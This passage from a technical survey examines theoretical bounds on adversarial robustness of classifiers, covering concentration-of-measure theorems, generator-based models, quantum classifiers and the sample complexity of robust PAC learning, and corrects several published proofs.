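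At a budget of 0.5, the theorem with exp(−πb²) guarantees nothing for a classifier with 1% error, since the bound on α is still 46%. The Gaussian map guarantees an adversarial risk of at least 14%. The diagonal half-space has a risk of 28%, so the true minimum for uniform inputs is between 14% and 28%, well above the 1% error but far below 99%.

Correlated pixels make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose pixel values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25. If they are independent, a budget of 0.5 raises the risk from 1% to at least 37%. If they have the extended CIFAR-10 spectrum, the same budget expands the best-placed error region only from 1% to 1.2%, and reaching 99% would take a budget of 33.

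Many tests instead limit the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the ℓ∞ distance. Prescott and colleagues, for example, use limits from 2/255 to 16/255 for CIFAR-10. Under this distance, even the uniform cube gives almost no guarantee. A classifier that is wrong exactly when the first pixel value is below 0.01 has an adversarial risk of only 4.1% with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Reaching 99% requires a budget of 0.98, enough to turn a pixel from black to nearly white. The standard Gaussian is no better. Prescott and colleagues show that the budget is again 4.65, but now each coordinate can change by that much, although the largest of 3,072 coordinates is usually only about 3.7 in size.

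Attacks on trained networks show how far away real classifiers' errors are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on photographs of 30 kinds of food at four resolutions, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which an attack succeeds on 90% of the correctly classified images. The Euclidean distance is the square root of n times this value. In the table, ResNet-50 is a widely used image network, and adversarial training means that the network also learned from attacked images.

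| Image size | n | ResNet-50 without a defence | ResNet-50 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.41 | 1.97 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.49 | 2.71 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 0.64 | 4.12 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 0.91 | 5.22 |

The undefended network fails at distances well below 2.4, so its errors are much closer than the uniform cube would guarantee. With adversarial training, the attack needs changes larger than 2.4 at the three larger sizes. Changes that large would be unnecessary if inputs were uniform in the cube and the network had an error rate of at least 1%. The attack may have missed closer errors, or photographs may be less concentrated than uniform points.

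The networks also differ from the uniform cube in that their distances grew with resolution, while the cube's guaranteed distance doesn't depend on n. If the networks' distances had stayed fixed, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold between the smallest and largest images. It fell about eightfold for the undefended network and less than sixfold for the trained one.

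## Concentration within each class, in generated data and in quantum states

The budgets so far assume that the whole input distribution is concentrated, but real classes may lie far apart with no inputs in between. Two equally likely clusters keep α at one half until the budget reaches the gap between them, so for smaller budgets the general theorem guarantees nothing about a classifier with an error rate below one half. This problem is most serious for the tasks that classifiers do best, because well-separated classes are the easiest to tell apart.

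### One class at a time

One reply is to ignore the gap between classes and apply the argument inside each class, as the example of the two concentric spheres suggested. Dohmatob (2019) generalized this idea into a theorem in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*. Let P_k be the class-conditional distribution for label k, and let B_k be the set of inputs that the classifier does not label k. The error rate on the class is ε_k = P_k(B_k). An adversary with budget b can get an input from class k misclassified exactly when the input lies in the b-expansion of B_k, so the adversarial risk for the class is the probability of that expansion under P_k. The calculation doesn't use the distance to the other classes.

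Under the corrupted-instance condition used here, the adversary succeeds if h(x') ≠ k, where k is the true label of the original input. The proof uses this condition because it has to expand one fixed set, and within a class the original label is fixed while the true label of x' may vary. Dohmatob's main theorem removes most of the difference between this condition and the error-region condition by measuring distance along the support of P_k, so that x' is still a possible member of class k. If the classes don't overlap, x' then still has the true label k, and the two conditions are equivalent.

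When the classes do overlap, the two conditions can disagree badly. Dohmatob opens with an example from Tsipras and colleagues, in which the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature agrees with the label 70% of the time. Each of the others is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. With 1,000 of these weak features and η = 0.096, the sign of their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an adversary who can move every feature by 2η, or about 0.19, can give the weak features under one label exactly the distribution they have under the other, and the accuracy drops below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most 7δ/3 under this attack. However, the altered input x' looks like a genuine member of the other class in all but one feature, and anyone who saw only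 x' would be right to give it that class's label.

Applying the theorem class by class also weakens the conclusion about total risk. Suppose ten classes are equally common and a classifier with 1% error makes all its mistakes on one of them. Its error on that class is 10%, and the theorem can imply that almost the whole class is at risk. It gives no bound for the other nine classes, which make up 90% of the inputs.

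### Transport and Marton's argument

Dohmatob assumes that each class satisfies Talagrand's transport inequality, known as T2. It compares two measures of how much another distribution ν differs from P_k:

$$W_2(\nu, P_k) \leq \sigma_k \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, P_k)} \quad\text{for every } \nu \text{ with a density relative to } P_k.$$

If P_k is a pile of sand to be reshaped into ν, W₂ is the smallest possible root-mean-square distance that the grains travel. KL is the relative entropy, the average under ν of the logarithm of the density of ν relative to P_k. The inequality means that if ν and P_k have similar densities, so that KL is small, they are also close in W₂. The constant σ_k is a noise level for the class. For a Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance, it is the standard deviation of one coordinate, in any dimension.

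Katalin Marton's argument turns T2 into a bound on the distance between two sets. Suppose that every point of A is at least D from every point of B. Let P_A be the distribution P restricted to A and rescaled, and define P_B in the same way. The density of P_A relative to P is 1/P(A) throughout A, so its relative entropy is ln(1/P(A)). Reshaping P_A into P_B moves every grain by at least D. It costs no more to go from P_A to P_B directly than to go through P, so

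$$D \leq W_2(P_A, P) + W_2(P, P_B) \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{P(A)}} + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{P(B)}}.$$

Now let A be the misclassified set B_k, and let B contain the inputs of class k that are more than b away from it. The probability of B is the robust accuracy on the class. Solving for this probability gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \exp\left(-\frac{(b - b_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right) \quad\text{for } b \geq b_k = \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon_k)}.$$

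The bound falls below 1 once the budget exceeds b_k, and it equals ε_k at 2b_k. At a budget of 2b_k, a classifier that is right on 99% of the class is therefore right on at most 1% of it under attack. For a standard Gaussian class with 1% error, 2b_k is 6.07, while the exact budget is 4.65. The proof does not use the intermediate step of expanding the error set to half the class, but its budget is still a sum of two separate square roots.

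Integrating the bound over b limits the average distance from an input of class k to a misclassified point:

$$\mathbb{E}\, d(x, B_k) \leq \sigma_k\left(\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon_k)} + \sqrt{\pi/2}\right).$$

Dohmatob's summary of the results has a 2 under the first square root, but his theorem does not, because the last line of the proof omits it. Without the 2, the upper bound fails for very accurate classifiers. For example, if the misclassified region is a half-space containing one hundred-millionth of a standard Gaussian class, the average distance to it is 5.61, but the bound without the 2 is 5.55.

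### Which classes satisfy T2

A class with density exp(−v) satisfies T2 if v curves upwards by at least 1/σ² in every direction. A Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ meets this condition with σ² equal to the largest eigenvalue of Σ, so the effective dimension of each class matters as it did for the whole distribution. Dohmatob calls this condition log-concavity, but it is stronger. T2 implies Gaussian decay, which log-concavity doesn't guarantee, so the KLS results don't establish T2.

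On a curved space, the Ricci curvature adds to the curvature of v, so uniform distributions on positively curved manifolds qualify with v constant. For a sphere of dimension m and radius r, σ is r/√(m − 1). The inner sphere of Gilmer and colleagues has m = 499 and r = 1. With 1% error, the average distance to an error is then at most 0.19, compared with about 0.10 from exact isoperimetry. (Dohmatob also lists tori, but no torus has positive Ricci curvature everywhere. A flat torus satisfies T2 for a different reason, as a product of circles.)

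Several operations also preserve T2, according to the slides of Dohmatob's conference talk. An L-Lipschitz map multiplies σ by at most L, as in the lemma for α. A product of distributions that satisfy T2 with the same constant also satisfies T2 with that constant. If we multiply a density by exp(−u) for a bounded function u, T2 still holds by a theorem of Holley and Stroock, but σ grows by a factor that Dohmatob gives as the exponential of the range of u.

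That factor becomes very large when a class has several clusters. If the density between two peaks falls to a thousandth of its value at the peaks, obtaining it from a log-concave density requires a u whose range is at least ln 1,000. Dohmatob's factor is then at least 1,000, and a noise level that large usually makes the threshold useless.

If the valley is completely empty, T2 fails for every σ. Let the class consist of two equally likely clusters a distance g apart, and let ν shift a small share δ of the probability from one to the other. The shifted grains travel at least g, so W₂ is at least g√δ. The relative entropy is only about 2δ², so T2 would require

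$$g\sqrt{\delta} \leq 2\sigma\delta, \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma \geq \frac{g}{2\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

As δ shrinks, the right-hand side exceeds any fixed σ. Marton's argument would also work with the average distance travelled instead of the root-mean-square, and that weaker inequality can hold for separate clusters. But the same calculation then gives σ ≥ g/2, which puts the threshold for 1% error at 1.5g or more, so the theorem would still guarantee nothing about changes smaller than the gap.

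We could split the class again and treat each cluster as its own class. Handwritten sevens with and without a crossbar might be two such clusters. This has the same drawback as before, since all the errors on sevens could fall in the rarer cluster. If a class splits into hundreds of small clusters, the guarantee may cover very little of it.

### Dohmatob's experiments

Both of Dohmatob's experiments limit the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any one feature. For p features he claims a threshold of σ_k√(2 ln(1/ε_k)/p), which is √p times smaller than the Euclidean one. This corollary is wrong because it assumes that a Euclidean step of length r never changes any feature by more than r/√p, but a step along one axis changes that feature by the full r.

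A half-space again gives a counterexample. Suppose that a class is standard Gaussian with 1,000 features and that the classifier is wrong when the first feature exceeds 2.326. The corollary implies that robust accuracy is at most 1% when every feature can change by up to 0.19. The actual robust accuracy is 98.4%, because only the change in the first feature affects whether the classifier is wrong. The safe version of the corollary keeps the original threshold b_k and uses the fact that no single feature changes by more than the Euclidean length of the step.

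The simulated experiment still appears to confirm the corollary. Dohmatob drew two Gaussian classes with means of η and −η in every feature, and trained a small network with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units to separate them. Its accuracy under attack fell slowly at first and then collapsed near the predicted threshold. (The number of features is 1,000 in the text but 10,000 in the caption.) This is probably because the network adds up all the features. Moving each of p features by b moves their sum by pb, while the random variation of the sum is only about √p, so changes of order 1/√p are enough to cause errors. This vulnerability is specific to classifiers that use the features in this way, and the half-space on the first feature is far more robust.

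The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A convolutional network with 98% accuracy showed the same pattern of slow decline, collapse and finally chance performance. Dohmatob takes this as a sign that the digits may be concentrated too, but says that a firmer conclusion needs more experiments. The evidence is weak because any network without a defence would probably produce a similar curve, whether or not the classes are concentrated. The theorem applies to every classifier, so a real test would compare the most robust known networks with a threshold computed from a measured σ_k. Dohmatob did not measure σ_k for the digits.

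### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi avoid the gap in another way, by modelling all classes together. Their images are g(z), where z is a standard Gaussian vector with d coordinates and g is a generator. They measure the generator's smoothness by a function ω that converts latent distances into image distances:

$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \leq \omega(\|z - z'\|).$$

For an L-Lipschitz generator, ω(t) = Lt. The adversary has to change the prediction. Let p_i be the share of generated images that the classifier labels i. The fraction of images from which an adversary with budget b = ω(t) can succeed is then at least

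$$\sum_i \left[\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i) + t\right) - (1-p_i)\right].$$

The proof by Fawzi and colleagues takes one label i at a time. The latent vectors with any other label have probability 1 − p_i, and exact Gaussian isoperimetry gives a lower bound on the probability added by expanding this set by t. Every added vector has label i and lies within t of a vector with a different label. The sets added for different labels don't overlap, so their probabilities can be summed. The generator maps latent vectors within t of each other to images within ω(t) of each other.

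With two equally common labels, the formula gives 95% for a budget of 2L, which is better than the rounded 80% in the general statement. With more labels, each image is closer to one with a different label. The table gives the latent distance within which at least half of the vectors have a neighbour with a different label. For d = 100, a typical latent vector has length 10.

| Equally common labels | Latent distance for half of the vectors | Share of typical length at d = 100 |
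|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 2.0% |

For two labels, the formula is exact if the boundary is a hyperplane in the latent space and ω is also exact. Other boundaries can be much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues consider a checkerboard of unit cubes with alternating labels. At d = 100, at least 99.4% of latent vectors lie within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4% for a hyperplane. They conclude that a robust classifier should have nearly linear boundaries in the latent space, whatever shape those boundaries take in image space.

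The number of pixels doesn't appear in these results. With images normalised as before, their typical length is √d, so a budget of 2L is small only when L is much smaller than √d. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of generated images in any direction is at most L², so L is at least √λ_max. If a Lipschitz generator reproduces the covariance of CIFAR-10, whose effective dimension is at most about 22, then 2L is at least 43% of an image's typical distance from the mean, whatever the latent dimension.

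A continuous generator cannot leave gaps between classes. It maps a connected Gaussian latent space to a connected set of images, so it must produce intermediate images between any two classes. Fawzi and colleagues permit jumps and separate clusters by allowing ω(0) to be positive, but their bound then covers only perturbation budgets above ω(0), the size of the largest jump. Using a separate generator for each class would also permit gaps. If each generator is Lipschitz, every class satisfies T2, and Dohmatob's theorem applies to each class separately.

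The theorem requires no true labelling, so it also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues argue that if human vision withstands all small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space. They see no contradiction at d = 100, where the bounds are still large, but warn that one could arise for bigger models. The theorem can therefore be used to argue against the generator model as well as against the existence of robust classifiers.

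A generator only approximates real photographs, and a further theorem allows for this. If the generated and real distributions are within δ of each other in the average transport distance, the bound on the average change grows by δ. The new bound is useful only if δ is smaller than the changes of interest. Fawzi and colleagues give no estimate of δ for their generators.

They also show that one change can fool two classifiers at once. If the two disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images and no label is too common, the probability that a single change alters both predictions is at least the general bound minus 2δ. For 2% disagreement and a budget of 2L, this probability is at least 79%.

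### Changes that stay in the distribution and changes that leave it

The proof finds an altered image that the generator could have produced. Fawzi and colleagues call the size of the smallest such change the in-distribution robustness of an image. A real attacker can use any array of pixels, and the size of the smallest change is then the unconstrained robustness. This is never larger than the in-distribution robustness, so the upper bounds hold for it as well.

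One might expect much stronger bounds against the freer adversary, but a simple construction rules them out. Take any classifier f, and build another that first replaces its input by the nearest generated image and then applies f. On generated images the two agree. Suppose that an adversary moves a generated image x to an arbitrary x' and changes the new classifier's answer. The generated image nearest to x', call it y, is no further from x' than x is, so

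$$\|x - y\| \leq \|x - x'\| + \|x' - y\| \leq 2\|x - x'\|.$$

Because y is a generated image with a different prediction, the unconstrained robustness of the new classifier is at least half of the in-distribution robustness of f. An adversary who leaves the distribution can therefore reduce the perturbation needed to fool this classifier by at most half. Finding the nearest generated image can be difficult, and the procedure needs an accurate generator.

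Fawzi and colleagues tested the bounds using a generator with d = 100 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. The table shows the distance within which the prediction changes for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or an image. The networks' values come from attacks, so the true distances may be smaller.

| Data and classifier | Error rate | Latent space | Images, in distribution | Images, unconstrained |
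|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: upper bound | | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10: upper bound | | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

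In the latent space, where the bound doesn't depend on the generator's smoothness, it is between two and seven times the robustness the networks achieve. In image space it is at least eleven times as high as the networks' robustness, even for changes that stay in the distribution. Much of the extra gap probably comes from ω, which is set by the direction in which the generator stretches most, while the nearest boundary may lie in another direction.

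After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier took changes ten times larger when they were unconstrained, but only 1.4 times larger when they had to stay in the generated distribution. So the training mostly removed nearby errors outside that distribution, which the concentration argument doesn't explain. Without the training, an adversary who left the distribution needed a change only a thirtieth as large as one who stayed in it, whereas the nearest-image construction allows a difference of at most a factor of two.

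The upper bounds for images are estimates. Fawzi and colleagues sampled 100 latent vectors and used gradient ascent to search for the largest change in the image within a given latent distance, so the reported bound is too low if the search missed a larger change. The 10% for CIFAR-10 is also for an easy adversarial task, changing the prediction for a quarter of the images. With ten equally common labels, this takes a latent distance of only 0.16, whereas raising a 1% error to 99% risk takes up to 4.65 in the same space.

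### Uniformly random quantum states

Results for quantum classifiers depend heavily on the choice of distribution. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. The pure state of n qubits is a vector of length 1 with N = 2ⁿ complex coordinates, so 20 qubits give about a million coordinates. Concentration strengthens with N, which grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

Liu and Wittek assume that the input is a uniformly random state, produced by applying a random unitary matrix to a fixed starting state. They then classify the matrices, whose concentration is known, and find that any classifier with a fixed positive error rate can tolerate a change in the matrix of order 1/√N. They see this as a threat to the advantage that quantum computers might have in classification.

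In Liu and Wittek's security argument, Alice can't prepare the state she wants to classify, so she asks Bob for copies, and Bob may send slightly different ones. Alice has to measure some copies to check that their fidelity is high enough. The fidelity of two pure states is the size of their inner product, which is 1 when they are the same. Liu and Wittek calculate that the fidelity must be within about 1/N² of 1 to keep the adversarial risk low. Estimating it that precisely takes at least on the order of N⁴ copies by the method they consider. If Bob instead builds the unitary circuit inside Alice's classifier and she makes the final measurement herself, they get the same figure for the number of times the device must be used. Needing that many copies or uses would cancel an exponential speed-up.

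The figure of 1/N² is wrong. The squared distance between two unitary matrices is a sum over N columns, and the state depends on only one of them. If a change spreads evenly, that column receives 1/N of the total, which gives 1/N². But an adversary may put a large part of the change into that column, and the proof reverses an inequality at this step.

A simple error region shows that the correct scale is 1/N. Suppose that a classifier is wrong about a state when the probability of measuring zero on every qubit exceeds 4.6/N. For large N, it is wrong about 1% of random states. The median state has a probability of 0.69/N, and moving it into the error region lowers the fidelity to about 1 − 0.86/N. For 20 qubits, the classifier's adversarial risk therefore stays below one half for any change that lowers the fidelity by less than about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Liu and Wittek's formula would put this limit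 at about 10⁻¹¹. With the correct precision of 1/N, their certification method needs on the order of N² copies instead of N⁴. That number is still exponential in the number of qubits, so their qualitative conclusion about uniformly random states still holds.

The classification task in this example is also odd because the label depends on a tiny difference in probability. For 20 qubits, the classifier has to separate a probability of 0.7 in a million from one of 4.4 in a million, and a device would need around a million copies of the state to tell them apart. In general, the probability of any fixed measurement outcome hardly varies from one random state to another, so a tiny change can alter a label that depends on it.

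### States that encode real data

In *Robust in Practice*, Liao and colleagues object that nobody wants to classify uniformly random states. A typical task is to encode images of the digits 0 and 1 as quantum states and tell them apart. Such states form a set of probability zero under the uniform distribution. If a third label covers everything that isn't a digit, that label has probability 1, and the theorem on prediction changes doesn't apply. If we force the classifier to divide all states equally between 0 and 1, the theorem applies, but its conclusion is about a random state, not one that encodes an actual digit.

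They replace the uniform distribution with the model of Fawzi and colleagues. A generator turns Gaussian noise into an image with n pixels, and each pixel then sets the state of one qubit. A pixel with brightness u between 0 and 1 becomes

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}u\right)|0\rangle + \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}u\right)|1\rangle,$$

so changing the brightness by δ rotates the qubit by πδ/2. Suppose that a small latent step changes the brightness by w in total, summed over all pixels. Spread evenly, this turns each qubit by πw/2n, and the distance between the two complete states is then at least

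$$\sqrt{1 - \cos^{2n}\left(\frac{\pi w}{2n}\right)} \approx \frac{\pi w}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

If w doesn't depend on the number of qubits n, the theorem's bound on the tolerable change shrinks like 1/√n. For uniformly random states, it shrinks like 1/√N, or 2^(−n/2). (The paper repeats the mistake about columns when it gives 2^(−n) for the trace norm, the distance it uses between states.) With n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, 1/√n is 0.036, while 2^(−n/2) is about 10⁻¹¹⁸.

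Even the milder rate depends on w staying fixed, but the total change in an image usually grows in proportion to its number of pixels. If a latent step changes the brightness by 5% of its range at every pixel, the formula gives 0.996 for 784 pixels, where 1 is the distance between perfectly distinguishable states. The bound then hardly restricts robustness. This supports the reply to Liu and Wittek, but it also suggests that the rate 1/√n comes more from the encoding and the assumption about w than from concentration.

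The result is an upper bound on robustness and doesn't guarantee that any quantum classifier reaches it. Liao and colleagues also propose a defence modelled on the nearest-image construction, in which the device measures each qubit separately, finds the pixel values that best match the measurements, and classifies a new state encoded from those values. They prove a lower bound on this defence's robustness, but it is very small. If the in-distribution robustness for 784 qubits is 0.1, the guaranteed unconstrained robustness is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

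### Later work on quantum classifiers

Simulated attacks show that quantum classifiers are vulnerable on structured data too. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Lu, Duan and Deng fooled classifiers of handwritten digits, topological phases of matter and the ground states of physical systems. None of these inputs are uniformly random states, so the concentration of such states can't explain the vulnerability. Gong and Deng showed in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2021) that one altered state can deceive several classifiers, and that one perturbation can make a given classifier misclassify many different inputs. According to the overview *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023), the perturbation strength needed to deceive k classifiers on random states grows only like log k.

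*Recent advances for quantum classifiers*, a 2021 review, still describes vulnerability through concentration as a fundamental feature of quantum classifiers, despite the objection to this theoretical claim. The 2023 overview gives the distance from a random state to the nearest adversarial example as of order 2^(−n), which is the right order for the loss of fidelity but too small for the distance itself. The 2021 review also covers robustness guarantees, which use quantum hypothesis testing to calculate how much noise a particular classifier is certain to tolerate. These guarantees hold for individual inputs and require no assumption about how the inputs are distributed.

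*Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (2022) found that quantum classifiers resisted attacks designed against classical networks, and that attacks designed against the quantum classifiers also fooled the classical networks. These results don't suggest that quantum classifiers are exponentially more fragile on images, but they concern attacks transferred from one model to another. An attacker with full access to the quantum classifier could still do better than a transferred attack.

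*Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a quantum classifier fell by up to 17% when gradient-based attacks changed its classical input by up to 0.5. Attacks on the rotation angles that encode the data produced no adversarial examples. Liao and colleagues point out that an attack like the successful ones, which changes data before it is encoded, is classical, so the classical bounds apply and the dimension of the quantum state space is not directly relevant.

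## What concentration implies for learning

The bounds so far assume a classifier that already makes errors. A learner could escape them by finding an error-free classifier, which has zero adversarial risk at every budget. Such a classifier exists in the realisable case, where the true labelling belongs to the class of rules that the learner searches. But in their paper on PAC learning, Diochnos and colleagues show that on a normal Lévy family, the number of labelled examples needed to find one, or to get close enough, can be exponential in the dimension.

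A probably approximately correct (PAC) learner receives m random inputs with their true labels. It must return a low-risk classifier with high probability, whichever labelling in a known class is the true one. Diochnos and colleagues require only that the adversarial risk be at most 90%, and they allow the learner to fail up to 49% of the time.

### Two labellings that look the same

Suppose the class contains two labellings, c₁ and c₂, that disagree only on a set Δ of probability 1/(100m). With probability at least 99%, none of the m training inputs is in Δ. The labelled examples are then identical under c₁ and c₂, so the learner returns the same classifier h for both. At every point of Δ, h disagrees with at least one of the two labellings, so under one of them it is wrong on at least half of Δ. So for at least one of the two labellings, the learner has an error rate of at least 1/(200m)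 with probability at least 49.5%.

The expansion theorem does the rest. In the scaling where typical distances are about n, an error rate of 1/(200m) grows to an adversarial risk of 90% once the budget exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{k_2}}\left(\sqrt{\ln(200\,k_1 m)} + \sqrt{\ln(10\,k_1)}\right).$$

A learner that withstands a budget of b must have enough examples to push this threshold up to b. Solving for m gives

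$$m \geq \frac{1}{200\,k_1}\exp\left[\left(b\sqrt{\frac{k_2}{n}} - \sqrt{\ln(10\,k_1)}\right)^2\right]$$

whenever the difference inside the square is positive. For b = ρn, the leading term in the exponent is k₂ρ²n, so the learner needs 2^Ω(ρ²n) examples, where Ω stands for "at least a constant multiple of".

| Budget b | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| A constant times √n | No growth with n |
| √n (log n)² | 2^Ω((log n)⁴), more than any polynomial |
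| n^0.9 | 2^Ω(n^0.8) |
| Every budget that grows more slowly than n | 2^Ω(n) |

The last row is about a learner that uses one sample size against every sublinear budget. Suppose this learner needed only 2^(γn) examples, with γ tending to zero as n grows. The budget γ^(1/3)n is still sublinear, but its bound has an exponent of order γ^(2/3)n, which is eventually much larger than γn, so 2^(γn) examples would be too few. For a single sublinear budget, such as n^0.9, the bound is subexponential.

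The argument shows that the number of examples grows faster than any polynomial once the budget b is well above √(n log n). Diochnos and colleagues leave open the exact budget at which the growth stops being polynomial.

### Half-spaces

Besides concentration, the theorem requires the class to contain pairs of labellings that disagree on sets of every size down to exponentially small ones. Half-spaces through the origin meet this condition when the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, because two half-spaces whose normal vectors are at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of the inputs, and θ can be as small as we like.

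For Gaussian inputs, we can replace the general bound with the exact isoperimetric bound. The table gives the result for n = 10,000, where a typical input has length 100.

| Budget as a share of typical length | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50 |
| 7.5% | 20 million |
| 10% | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20% | 3 × 10⁷⁵ |

Without an adversary, a learner needs on the order of n/ε examples for an error rate of ε, or around a million for 1%.

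Even these numbers are too optimistic for a learner that returns half-spaces. If its half-space is tilted from the true one by any angle, the inputs on which it errs form a thin double wedge that touches the true boundary everywhere. An adversary can then turn any input into an error by moving it to the true boundary. 90% of Gaussian inputs lie within 1.645 of that boundary, which is 1.6% of the typical input's length. More examples don't help unless they reduce the angle to exactly zero. Diochnos and colleagues remark that robust learning is impossible with any number of examples if half-spaces can have arbitrary real coefficients.

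Finite precision can change this drastically. Suppose every coefficient of the half-space is +1 or −1. Changing one coefficient turns the normal vector by about 2/√n, so any two such half-spaces disagree on at least 0.64% of inputs when n = 10,000. There are 2ⁿ candidates, and about 1.1 million examples rule out all the wrong ones with probability 99%. The learner then has an error-free classifier that is robust at every budget, although the inputs are as concentrated as before. Searching through 2ⁿ candidates may be infeasible, but the theorem concerns the number of examples, not computing time. The exponential bound therefore holds only if the precision of the coefficients grows with the dimension.

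Where close pairs exist and the true half-space is random, the lower bound holds for at least half of all targets, because it holds for at least one target in every close pair. An attacker who can also delete the few training examples in Δ can prevent the learner from ever separating the pair.

### Polynomial bounds for corrupted instances

Other researchers, using the corrupted-instance definition, had found that robust learning needs only polynomially more data than ordinary learning. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) is the clearest comparison because it also treats half-spaces. It replaces each classifier with a modified version that outputs a label that always counts as wrong when the input's distance from the original decision boundary is within the budget. The modified classifier has the same risk without an attack as the original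 has under attack, so ordinary learning theory applies to the class of modified classifiers.

That theory measures the size of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. Cullina and colleagues prove that the modified class has the same dimension for any budget in the usual distances, and derive a bound on the number of examples of order

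$$\frac{n\log(n/\tau) + \log(1/\delta)}{\tau^2}.$$

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and τ is the excess risk, which is the learner's adversarial risk minus that of the best half-space. The bound holds for every input distribution, including the Gaussian.

The two results don't conflict, because they compare the learner with different standards. The next table again uses Gaussian inputs, and the learned half-space is off by a tiny angle.

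| Budget | Learned half-space, either definition | True half-space, error-region | True half-space, corrupted-instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 68% | 0 | 68% |
| 2 | 95% | 0 | 95% |

The learned half-space has nearly the same risk under both definitions. An adversary can move most inputs across the true boundary, so the true half-space does no better under the corrupted-instance definition, and the learner counts as successful because it has reached the best possible result. The learner fails under the error-region definition because the true half-space has zero risk there.

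More general polynomial bounds have the same form. Diochnos and colleagues cite Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), who bound the extra data that robust learning requires, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), who prove that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable under the corrupted-instance definition. However, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, point out that the bound of Montasser and colleagues also involves a dual VC dimension, which can make it exponential rather than polynomial in the ordinary VC dimension.

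Under truth proximity, the two definitions agree and the polynomial bounds guarantee a small total risk. This is consistent with the exponential bound because truth proximity fails at these budgets in a concentrated space with two sizeable classes. The exponential bound on half-spaces applies to a task where small perturbations can easily change the true label, which is probably not true of photographs.

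### Which budgets allow efficient learning

On strings of n random bits, when the adversary can flip b bits, the general argument gives a lower bound of 2^Ω(b²/n) on the number of examples, which is useful only once b reaches about √n. Gourdeau and colleagues prove a much stronger bound for monotone conjunctions, the rules that give a positive label when every bit in some chosen subset is 1. For every constant κ below 2, any robust learner needs at least 2^(κb) examples once n and b are large enough. The bound also holds for any class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including half-spaces.

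The proof takes two conjunctions of 2b bits each, with no bits in common. Each is true for only one string in 2^(2b), so a moderate training set probably has no positive examples of either. But about half of all strings already have at least b of a given conjunction's 2b bits switched on, and an adversary with a budget of b can switch on the rest. The adversary can therefore change almost half of all strings into ones where the two conjunctions disagree. Any classifier mislabels each of these changed strings for at least one of the conjunctions, so its adversarial risk is at least about 25% for one of them.

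With b = 10, each conjunction has 20 bits, and a sample of 363,000 examples has at least a 50% chance of containing no positive example of either. With b = 20, the same is true of a sample of about 4 × 10¹¹. These figures hold for strings of any length n ≥ 4b, so when n = 10,000, a budget of 20 is only 0.2% of the string. This bound is stronger than the general one because a region defined by a few bits expands much faster than the slowest-expanding region of equal probability.

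Conjunctions can be learned efficiently when the adversary can flip up to about log n bits of the input. Suppose it can flip log₂n bits of a random n-bit string. About half of the bits in a conjunction are usually on already, so the adversary can typically make only conjunctions of at most about 2log₂n bits true. Such a conjunction is true for at least about one string in n², so a polynomial number of examples will reveal it. The learner may miss longer conjunctions, but the adversary can rarely make them true.

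Gourdeau and colleagues extend this result to k-decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules that each test at most k bits, where the first applicable rule determines the label. The result holds for any log-Lipschitz input distribution, not just the uniform one. Log-Lipschitz means that flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a fixed factor. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm until its error rate is extremely small, and the proof shows that log n flips cannot expand an error region of this kind much. The bound on the number of examples is polynomial but enormous. For k = 3 and uniform inputs, it grows like 1/ε to a power of about 134 million, though better bounds exist for simpler lists.

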